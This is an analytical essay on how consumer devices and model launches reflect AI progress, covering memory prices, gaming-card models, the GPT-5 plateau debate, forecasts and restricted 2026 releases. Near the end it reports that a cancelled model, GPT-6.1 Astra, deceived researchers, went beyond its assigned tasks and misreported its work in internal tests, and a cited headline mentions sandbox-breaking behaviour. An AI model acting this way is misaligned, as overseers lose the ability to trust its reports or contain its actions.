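IDC's December forecast was a little better for 2026 but far worse for 2027, with 953 million phones expected at an average price of $682. Gangwar (2026) notes in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that this would be the first year since 2012 with fewer than a billion. IDC had previously forecast a fall of only 2.9% for 2027, according to 72news.ru's *Спрос ИИ на память обвалил мировой прогноз поставок смартфонов* (2026). Professional forecasters with detailed industry data thus misjudged the following year by a wide margin, which is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating any technology trend over a decade.

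In Gangwar's summary of what IDC reported, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders account for about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. This roughly matches the common explanation that AI takes half of the world's memory. However, the figure measures the capacity that buyers have reserved, which may differ from what AI servers actually use, and the summary doesn't specify whether all the supply agreements are for AI. The half is therefore a rough estimate of how much capacity phone makers can't get, and a less certain estimate of how much AI uses.

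Higher memory prices are clearly the largest cause. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, the average price of DRAM rose 47% and that of NAND 63%, 72news.ru reports. IT之家's *IDC 预计：智能手机、个人电脑出货将连续 2 年出现双位数百分比下滑* (2026) lists more expensive processors and capacitors and a weaker economy among the other causes in IDC's December forecast.

#### What the shortage did to phone prices

The rise in memory prices affected cheap phones most, because memory makes up more of their cost. Memory cost nearly 300% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year before, and it accounted for more than 65% of the cost of parts in the cheapest phones, according to IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026). If memory now makes up $65 of every $100 of parts, the same memory cost about $16 a year earlier. If the other $35 of parts kept the same price, the total rose from about $51 to $100, roughly doubling in a year.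 For a phone in which memory had been a tenth of the cost, the same increase would have raised the total by about 30%.

Manufacturers responded by cutting back on the cheapest phones. Gangwar reports that they shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025 and that IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

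This change in the mix of phones exaggerates the rise in the average price. IDC's figures imply an average of about $455 in 2025. Suppose phones below $200 cost $130 on average and all others $690, which would produce that average. If manufacturers then shipped the mix that IDC expects for 2027 without changing any prices, the average would rise to about $584. The change in mix would then account for more than half of the increase to $682. Some phones may have left the cheap group because their prices rose above $200, so the calculation doesn't prove that prices rose only a little for phones that stayed on sale. But the $682 average doesn't mean that the same phone would cost 50% more.

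Memory became about four times as expensive in 2026, and some manufacturers cut their phones' specifications to save money, as Savov reports. The memory shortage arose because AI developers were buying so much hardware. Disappointing phones were in this case a side effect of rapid growth in AI, so anyone who judged the progress of computing by that year's consumer products would have wrongly concluded that it had reversed.

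#### How quickly the supply of hardware can respond

The shortage also suggests that the time needed to expand memory production could limit a takeoff. It began in late 2025, and steeply rising prices gave manufacturers a strong reason to make more memory. But IDC expects no relief until new capacity becomes available in the second half of 2028, almost three years into the shortage, and it expects much of that capacity to go to AI and servers first. According to IT之家, some long-term supply agreements already run to 2030 or 2031.

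If AI went from human level to far beyond it within a few months, there would be little time to build factories. Developers would have to rely on better software, existing hardware and supplies diverted from other users. The phone market shows that they could divert a good deal for a while, but memory already installed in phones is of little use to a data centre. A takeoff over several years would leave time to build new factories, if somebody paid for them early enough.

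This limit applies to hardware made in today's factories. AI that sped up the design and construction of factories might shorten the delay, but no AI system has yet done so enough to affect IDC's forecasts. Buyers' willingness to sign agreements up to 2031 is evidence that they expect strong demand for AI for years, but not that they expect superintelligence, since steady growth in the use of ordinary AI systems would justify the same contracts.

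### Frontier models on a gaming card

Gaming graphics cards differ greatly from phones when judged by the AI models they can run. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing less than $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used open-weight models small enough to fit in the card's memory.

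Memory is the main limit on which models fit on a gaming card. The largest models in Epoch AI's comparison have about 33 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. At 16 bits each, these take up 66 gigabytes, about twice what the RTX 5090 can hold. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the total to about 17 gigabytes but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Epoch AI lists the original GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has never confirmed. If it is right, GPT-4 was more than 50 times as large as the gaming-card models that later overtook it.

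Epoch AI's data cover four scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, and the Artificial Analysis index combines several benchmarks. The LMArena rating comes from people who vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. We can calculate from the release dates and scores how long a small model took to catch up with each leading model. The table's third column gives the months until some small model matched the leading model on GPQA Diamond, and the last column gives the months until a single small model matched or beat it on all four scores.

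| Leading model | Released | Science questions only | All four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 7 months | 12 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 months | 12 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 5 months | 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 3 months | 9 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | Not by August 2025 | Not by August 2025 |

The stricter delays, 9 to 12 months, are at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. They seem to be getting shorter, but four cases are too few to establish a trend. When the data ended, o1 had gone unmatched for eight months, though the best small model had come close, scoring 74% on the science questions compared with o1's 75%.

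Epoch AI cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the delay in everyday use may be longer than the scores suggest. The difference between the two columns supports this. QwQ-32B-Preview, a small model from Alibaba, is an extreme example. It answered 56% of the science questions correctly in November 2024, slightly more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 54% five months earlier. But its LMArena rating was 1,169, against 1,340 for Claude. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would have preferred its answer to Claude's only about 27% of the time.

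Conversely, Google's Gemma 3 27B had a higher LMArena rating than that version of Claude in March 2025 but answered only 43% of the science questions. A claim that a gaming card "matches the frontier" is therefore much stronger if one model matches on several measures. None of the four measures directly tests whether a model can finish a task that would take a skilled person many hours.

#### The same card, a better model

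The improvement on gaming cards came mostly from the models. In September 2024 the best small model on the science questions was Qwen2.5 32B, with 47%. Ten months later EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model of the same size from LG, reached 74%. A single year's new phone chips don't bring a comparable improvement, and anyone who already owned a suitable gaming card could have gotten this one by downloading the newer model.

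Part of that gain comes from more computation per answer, because the later model reasons at length before it replies. Small models also benefit from large ones. DeepSeek trained small models on the output of its much larger R1 model, and one of them was the first in Epoch AI's data to match the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science questions. Such catch-up progress doesn't show that the frontier itself has become cheap to advance.

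The finding dates from August 2025, and the hardware has since become more expensive. Kundu reports that the memory shortage has pushed up the prices of graphics cards, solid-state drives and hard drives. Memory also limits which models phones can run. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which is half the memory of an iPhone 17, and the operating system and other apps need memory too. IDC points out that AI that runs on phones is arriving just as the memory it needs has become scarce and expensive. If the shortage continues, people may increasingly rely on models in data centres even though small models keep improving.

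### When a consumer device is evidence about AI

When the owner of a gaming card downloads a newer model, the hardware stays the same, so the difference in performance measures progress in AI software. Running the same task on newer hardware measures progress in chips. A yearly phone release is weak evidence of either kind of progress, because it changes the chip, the software, the camera and sometimes the price all at once, and the manufacturer decides how much of each improvement to pass on to buyers.

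We should also expect small yearly improvements in phones whether or not a rapid takeoff is coming. A takeoff would depend on budgets, algorithms and perhaps AI systems that improve AI, and none of these has to make this year's phone much better than last year's. Because small improvements are about equally likely either way, they are not evidence for or against a takeoff. The same is true of large improvements, such as a sudden leap in battery life.

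The delay on gaming cards is more informative. If small models stay about nine months behind the leading models, their scores follow the same curve nine months later. Anyone with a good card can then check how fast AI was improving nine months ago without trusting a developer's own tests. A growing delay would suggest that the leading models were improving faster than the small ones, or that the newest abilities needed more memory and computation than a card provides.

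But the gap in ability can widen even if the delay stays constant. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year. A model that is nine months behind then has about 59% of the leader's ability. If ability doubles every four months instead, that model has only about 21%. During a rapid takeoff, the models people could run at home might therefore improve faster than ever and still fall far behind the best ones. These delays also start from a model's public release, so a developer that kept its best model private for some months would be further ahead than the table suggests.

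## The launch of GPT-5: one release read as a plateau

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, almost two and a half years after GPT-4. Many users were disappointed, and within a few weeks several publications asked whether AI had stopped improving. The release seemed to confirm the view of those who expected AI to advance as gradually as phones.

### What Altman promised and what OpenAI released

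Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been raising expectations for more than a year. In March 2024 he said he expected the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (Fortune, 2024). He promised a "similar" leap again in February 2025, according to Futurism. Shortly before the launch he said on a podcast that GPT-5 had solved a problem he couldn't, which made him feel "useless" (NDTV, *I Feel Useless*).

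OpenAI also issued a more cautious notice, quoted by a reader on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In it, OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that it planned to release nothing that good at mathematics for many months. GPT-5 would therefore not be OpenAI's best system, at least in mathematics.

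The name GPT-5 covered several models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions, and a slower "thinking" model reasoned at length before answering the harder ones. A program called a router judged each question and chose between them. GPT-5 replaced five older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, and was also available to free users. OpenAI called it a "significant leap in intelligence" and reported that the thinking model's answers were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error.

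The router failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", Altman explained in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces.

A router can change how often users get correct answers even when the models stay the same. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the thinking model answers 90% of hard questions correctly and the fast model 50%. If the router sends 80% of hard questions to the thinking model, users get correct answers to 82% of them. If it sends none, they get 50%. People who had chosen o3 by hand could therefore get worse answers than before, even if the new thinking model was better than o3.

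Other complaints had little to do with ability. Users missed the warmer tone of GPT-4o, and *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the backlash forced OpenAI to bring the older model back. But by Altman's account, traffic from outside programs that use OpenAI's models roughly doubled within a day, so at least some customers wanted the new model.

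But bugs and tone can't explain all of the disappointment. TechTalks' *OpenAI’s GPT-5* cites an internal OpenAI test built from real research and engineering problems that had delayed the company's work. GPT-5 solved 2% of them, the same as o3. This is a small piece of evidence against a rapid takeoff, because the test concerns whether AI can speed up AI research. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted by Futurism, found that other models mostly outperformed GPT-5 in his team's tests. But one benchmark cost only $30 to run with GPT-5, compared with $400 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

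### The case for a plateau

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, an article for The New Yorker, gave the most detailed argument that progress had stalled. He began with a 2020 paper in which a team at OpenAI measured how language models improve with size and training. The team found a scaling law, which for training compute has the form

$$L = \left(\frac{F_0}{F}\right)^{a}$$

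where $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $F$ is training compute, and $F_0$ and $a$ are constants. GPT-3 and GPT-4 both fell on the predicted curve, Newport said in a radio interview that NSPR (2025) published, but at some point after GPT-4 progress became much flatter.

His main evidence was a series of large models that disappointed their makers. According to a press report he cites, OpenAI had found by the autumn of 2024 that a model code-named Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI later released Orion as GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the model didn't clearly beat its competitors either.

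Developers then turned to post-training. Newport compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to tuning it, which can make a family car faster but can't turn it into a Ferrari. He accepts that GPT-5 wrote better code than earlier models but considers such gains narrow. He also cites researchers at Apple who found that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to zero once puzzles passed a modest level of complexity. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and longtime critic of the field, told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024.

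Newport's argument is weaker when he describes the scaling law as a steep curve like a hockey stick. The 2020 paper put $a$ at about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduces the error by only about 11%, and a hundred times as much reduces it by about 21%. From the start, the law predicted small improvements from large increases in compute. People were impressed by the new abilities that came with those small improvements, and the formula doesn't predict abilities.

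For the same reason, users' disappointment doesn't show that the law has failed. Showing that would take measurements of error above the predicted curve, which neither side published. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, who had an obvious interest in defending the law, insisted that "our scaling laws still hold". But he and Newport could both be right, because the law might hold exactly even if another 11% reduction in error was no longer worth ten times the cost.

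The AI researcher Yannic Kilcher, quoted in TechTalks, called the moment the "Samsung Galaxy era of LLMs" (large language models). Each new model would be a small improvement, like a new Samsung phone with a slightly better camera or a faster processor, and companies would concentrate on uses that make money. In his blog post *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport wrote that a reviewer's lukewarm praise for GPT-5 would suit the iPhone 16 better than a technology that defines a generation.

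The comparison is right in one respect, since OpenAI, like phone makers, used some of its technical progress to lower prices. Processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $37.50 with GPT-4 and $3.44 with GPT-5, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Judging progress only by the best answers would miss that elevenfold fall in price.

The view that AI had reached a plateau soon spread to politics. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His evidence was that the leading models were clustering around similar scores and none was pulling ahead. This counts against one kind of takeoff, in which a single developer leaves all others behind, but it doesn't show how fast the models are improving as a group.

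### How large the step from GPT-4 was

Altman had promised that the leap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so Epoch AI compared the two. No single benchmark works well for both leaps. GPT-3 scored close to zero on the tests that were still hard in 2025, and by then the best models had almost reached the maximum score on the tests where GPT-3 had scored well above zero. Epoch AI therefore used different benchmarks for each leap, choosing ones that people in the field often cited at the time and that the earlier model struggled with. It measured the gains in percentage points and found dramatic improvements both times.

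Obsolete gives some scores that show why the choice matters.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44% | 86% | A few points higher |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0% | 67% | 93.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | | 2.8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 65% |
| Difficult mathematics problems | | 9.3% (GPT-4o) | Almost 97% (GPT-5 pro) |

A writer for New Scientist used the first two rows to argue that progress was slowing. But GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU, and its successor could gain at most 14. On HumanEval, the conclusion depends on how we measure improvement. GPT-4 gained 67 points and GPT-5 gained only 26, but GPT-4 cut the failure rate by a factor of three, from 100% to 33%, and GPT-5 cut it by a factor of five, to 6.6%.

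The last two rows favour GPT-5, but they have their own problems. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came out after the original GPT-4, which probably makes the gain look too small. GPT-5 pro is the most powerful and expensive version of GPT-5, which makes the gain look too large.

Epoch AI's method partly guarantees a large gain. If a model does poorly on a test, later scores have more room to rise than fall, and people are more likely to keep citing a test on which models make progress. The method treats both steps alike, so comparing them is fairer than relying on either figure alone. Still, developers aimed their post-training at problems with easily checked answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, which also make convenient benchmarks. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and the choice of tests subjective. The results show that GPT-5 was a large advance on the tests people cared about,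 but not necessarily in general.

METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling. GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gain was smaller but took five months less, so the average doubling time was between six and seven months in both periods.

#### Why a large step felt small

Few people in August 2025 were moving directly from GPT-4 to GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 in between, and its competitors had released many more models. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article on the launch, reports that competition had pushed companies to release smaller upgrades more often.

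Obsolete cites a combined score from several benchmarks on which GPT-4 gets 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 gets 69. If that score had risen steadily over the 29 months between the two releases, it would have gained about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, someone who already used o3, which came out less than four months before GPT-5, would have seen only about six points of the 44-point gain when GPT-5 launched.

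In 2023 the opposite happened. People who had just discovered ChatGPT were using GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had built from technology about a year old. GPT-4 then gave them several improvements at once. OpenAI had no real competitor then and could hold back a much better model while the public got used to a worse one.

The number in the name was also partly a marketing decision. The forecaster Peter Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that OpenAI should have given the name to o1, the first model to reason at length before answering. Obsolete suggests o3, which raised scores on some of the hardest tests by more than ten percentage points. If OpenAI had used the name for either model, the same models would have come out on the same dates, but the headlines about GPT-5 would probably have been different.

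Wildeford found GPT-5 unimpressive in several ways. It scored below Claude Opus 4.1 on an independent test of software skills and failed to beat Grok 4 on a test of abstract reasoning. A mathematician whose judgement he trusts noticed no improvement in his work. But Wildeford didn't think AI was slowing down, because these results were roughly what he had expected from earlier trends.

He had made one such forecast in numbers, expecting GPT-5 to have a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% chance of a value between 1.4 and 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The forecast was good, but it is weaker support for a steady trend than it seems, because the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 4.5 hours. At the pace of the previous five years, that range covers more than a year of progress, so a single measurement could hardly have revealed a slowdown that had begun a few months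 earlier.

After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought reasoning models might improve at extraordinary speed during 2025. If they had been right, GPT-5 should have been far better than it was, so Wildeford considers its launch strong evidence against their view.

### A model that used less compute

Newport's argument is about what happens as developers make training runs larger, but GPT-5 was probably not a larger run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP of pre-training compute to continue that pattern.

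Epoch AI's explanation is again the shift to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers found techniques for training models to reason that made additional post-training far more useful. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. Suppose a model has $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million, about ninefold. (The tenfold saving in pre-training is itself a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks.)

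OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Post-training takes carefully prepared data and many experiments, which cost more on a larger model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023.

The estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 didn't show that OpenAI needed less compute overall, and it couldn't show what another hundredfold increase in training compute would have achieved.

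GPT-5 did offer indirect evidence about pre-training, because OpenAI had chosen to spend its compute elsewhere. Wildeford guessed from GPT-5's speed that OpenAI had built it on a model about as small as GPT-4o. If a larger base model had helped enough to justify the cost and delay, the company would presumably have used one. Newport was probably right that pre-training had become a relatively poor investment by 2025. His conclusion that AI might not improve much for a while also requires that the gains from post-training would soon run out.

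Post-training compute could not keep growing at the same rate for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training, it catches up after two such increases, or eight months. From then on, each further increase greatly raises the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI therefore expected the pause in training compute growth to end, and thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 had, unless a shortage of good training data or other problems prevented this.

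### Forecasters who lengthened their timelines

Some people who rejected the idea of a plateau still concluded that advanced AI was further away than they had thought. The clearest account is Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), which forecasts when AI will be able to do all AI research and development (R&D) without human help.

| Full automation of AI R&D | Estimate in early 2025 | Estimate after GPT-5 |
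|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| From 2029 to the end of 2032 | 25% | 30% |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% |

The post gives the probabilities for the start of 2029 and the start of 2033, and the other values follow by subtraction. The forecaster moved ten percentage points out of the earliest period and put half of them in the next four years. The forecaster therefore became much less confident in automation by the start of 2029, but only slightly less confident in automation by the start of 2033.

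At the start of 2025, the forecaster saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, in which AI might complete eight-hour software tasks half the time by August. GPT-5 reached that success rate on tasks of about two hours. Developers had greatly expanded post-training and completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, but no sudden jump followed.

The forecast also depends on how much remains after AI can do long tasks. The post gives only about a 25% chance that AI will complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Fully automating research engineering might then take about two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Even if AI reached the month-long milestone at the start of 2028, the central estimates for the remaining steps would put full automation well after the start of 2029.

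When a reader asked whether this was too strong a reaction to a single model, the author replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the change came from 2025 as a whole and that GPT-5 only prompted them to write it down. The post also cites the year's progress as evidence against a plateau, because progress on software tasks had been somewhat faster than the historical average.

Wildeford left his median date for AGI at 2033. One of his readers pointed out that even a result exactly on trend should make such a median slightly later. Forecasts of this kind have a long tail of very late dates, so the average date is later than the median. Evidence that a trend is continuing makes both very early and very late dates less likely, which leaves the average about where it was but moves the median closer to it.

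### What followed

In his blog post, Newport had asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". Eight months after the launch, AI had clearly become better at programming. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had rewritten a 16,000-line collection of bioinformatics programs without human help, a task that Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. Scores on broader sets of tests also kept rising in 2026.

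Newport's forecast was more careful than his article's title suggests. He expected gradual advances in general but dramatic change in a few fields, including programming. The bioinformatics task fits that exception, and post-training should help most with this sort of work because the new programs can be checked against the originals. So this result refutes a general plateau, but it is weak evidence about whether AI improved as much at work that is harder to check.

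Two critics whom Newport interviewed expected the market for generative AI to be small. The technology analyst Ed Zitron predicted $50 billion, and Marcus allowed for perhaps $100 billion. Wildeford was already forecasting $32 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by the end of 2025, which left little room for growth under Zitron's figure. In 2026 annual spending on AI data centres approached $1 trillion. Companies could hardly recover that from a market as small as the critics expected, though the spending reflects what companies believe and doesn't show how much customers will pay.

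Newport remained sceptical. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (June 2026) recommended one of his New York Times essays when Anthropic was suggesting that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successor.

In August 2025 it was reasonable to suspect that progress was slowing, but harder to justify a confident belief in a plateau. Several expensive models had disappointed, OpenAI had promised more than it delivered, and the largest gains were in fields that most users never tested. But people knew within a day that the router had broken, and anyone could compare GPT-5's scores with GPT-4's. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute, published in September, removed much of the reason to treat the launch as a test of scale.

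People who said GPT-5 was on trend turned out to be right that progress would continue. But they were partly lucky, because one imprecise measurement on a trend line can't show that the trend will last another year.

The longer timelines in Redwood Research's post were a sensible response to a year without very fast progress, and nobody can check the forecasts for 2029 and 2033 yet. The post also expected AI to complete two-week tasks half the time around the start of 2028. Claude Opus 4.6 finished a task of roughly that length almost two years before that. This suggests, though only weakly, that the forecast was too slow, since a model may complete one well-defined task of that length long before it can complete half of them.

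## AI models of 2026 that the public could not fully use

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could try GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2026 that was no longer true of the best models. Some went only to paying customers, some only to organisations that the developer had vetted, and OpenAI cancelled the release of one. People who judge AI by the chatbot they use may therefore be judging an older or weaker system. How much this misleads them depends mostly on how long the public waits for models that developers already have.

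### Free and paid versions

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. The first three rows of the table come from Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, which relies on press reports. The last row comes from Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, published in July 2026.

| Date | Paying users | All users | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 6 million | 110 million | 5.5% |
| December 2024 | 16 million | 350 million | 4.6% |
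| April 2025 | 20 million | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2026 | over 50 million | over 900 million | about 5.6% |

The share hardly changed in two and a half years, while the number of people who don't pay grew from about 100 million to about 850 million.

In April 2025, free users mostly got GPT-4o or the small GPT-4.1-mini. Epoch AI notes that free models are usually far worse than the best ones, and that developers tightly limit free use of the best models if they allow it at all. The gap narrowed that August, when OpenAI gave free users access to GPT-5, but some features still lagged far behind. In April 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024, even though many people would expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one.

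The newest models went to subscribers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its most capable model, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, which came out the same month, lists five plans, all of them paid. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Fable is available "to all users", but the company was contrasting it with a version that customers have to apply for. Free users don't get Opus, the tier below Fable, either, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). They have only Anthropic's two lower tiers.

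How much people lose without access to the top model, Fable 5.2, depends heavily on the task. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 scored 41% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, and Opus 5.5 scored 21%. On a difficult programming test, Fable 5.2 scored 49% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%, and on one ranking of office work Opus 5.5 came out slightly ahead.

Professional users see new models much sooner. Epoch AI found that developers who pay for Anthropic's models by usage moved almost entirely to the latest model within two months.

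### Who could use Claude Mythos

Anthropic let its staff use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and said it had no plans to make it generally available. In the model's system card, a published report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed this decision to a large increase in capabilities. The company was most concerned about cybersecurity. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often work out how to exploit them without human help.

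Twelve organisations, including Anthropic, Apple, Google and Microsoft, were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also got access. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

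A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as more capable than any earlier Anthropic release, with safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer of these safeguards, remained restricted.

| Who got access | Date in 2026 | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 0 |
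| About 50 organisations | 7 April | 42 |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 98 |
| Customers in general, as Fable 5 | 9 June | 105 |

The public therefore waited about three and a half months for a model of this class, and learned that the model existed six weeks into that wait. Someone reading Anthropic's announcements on 2 June would hardly have expected the release that came the following week.

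Governments can also create a gap. On 12 June Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because a US export-control directive required it to stop foreign nationals from using them (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, when *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported the end of the dispute. For almost three weeks, anyone who measured AI progress by the models they could use would have seen a decline.

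Since then Anthropic has released each new version in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. In October Anthropic set up three levels of access for security teams, and at the end of November it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

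Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are practically identical for most work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. The difference is larger in cybersecurity and biology, and easy to misjudge. When Fable's safeguards flag a cybersecurity question, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology questions. Opus 4.8 was already on the market on 2 June, so anyone who tested Fable 5.2 on a flagged cybersecurity question in November was usually testing a model at least five months old.

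These cases are becoming rarer. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI divided access in a similar way when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It first gave the model to a limited set of organisations so that they could fix vulnerabilities before others could exploit them, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Subscribers were to follow within days. But OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

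OpenAI rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, a level it had never assigned to a model before. The rating means the model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the same kind of skill. Ordinary subscribers could not use this ability.

### Models that OpenAI did not release

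OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had cancelled it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help, but that in internal tests the model tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's milder explanation, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

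The company also paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity reports that this model scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

Public releases between September and November showed one modest improvement and a large price cut. They didn't show whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much more capable than the model that replaced it. The shelved model shows that a system can become better at long tasks and less fit for sale at the same time, in which case releases understate progress in ability. But if the model's faults made its work unreliable, part of that progress was of little use to anyone, including OpenAI.

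OpenAI has also shown results from unreleased models. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had done something similar on a smaller scale in December 2024, when it announced o3's scores about four months before the public could use the model.

### Progress on work that few people ask for

Even with full access, most people might not notice much improvement. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) made an early version of this argument in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, three weeks after the o3 announcement. In June 2023, the best model had barely beaten guessing on the hardest set of graduate-level science questions. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 had overtaken human experts, and o3 then improved on its score by about 10%. The best score on a test of real software problems had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

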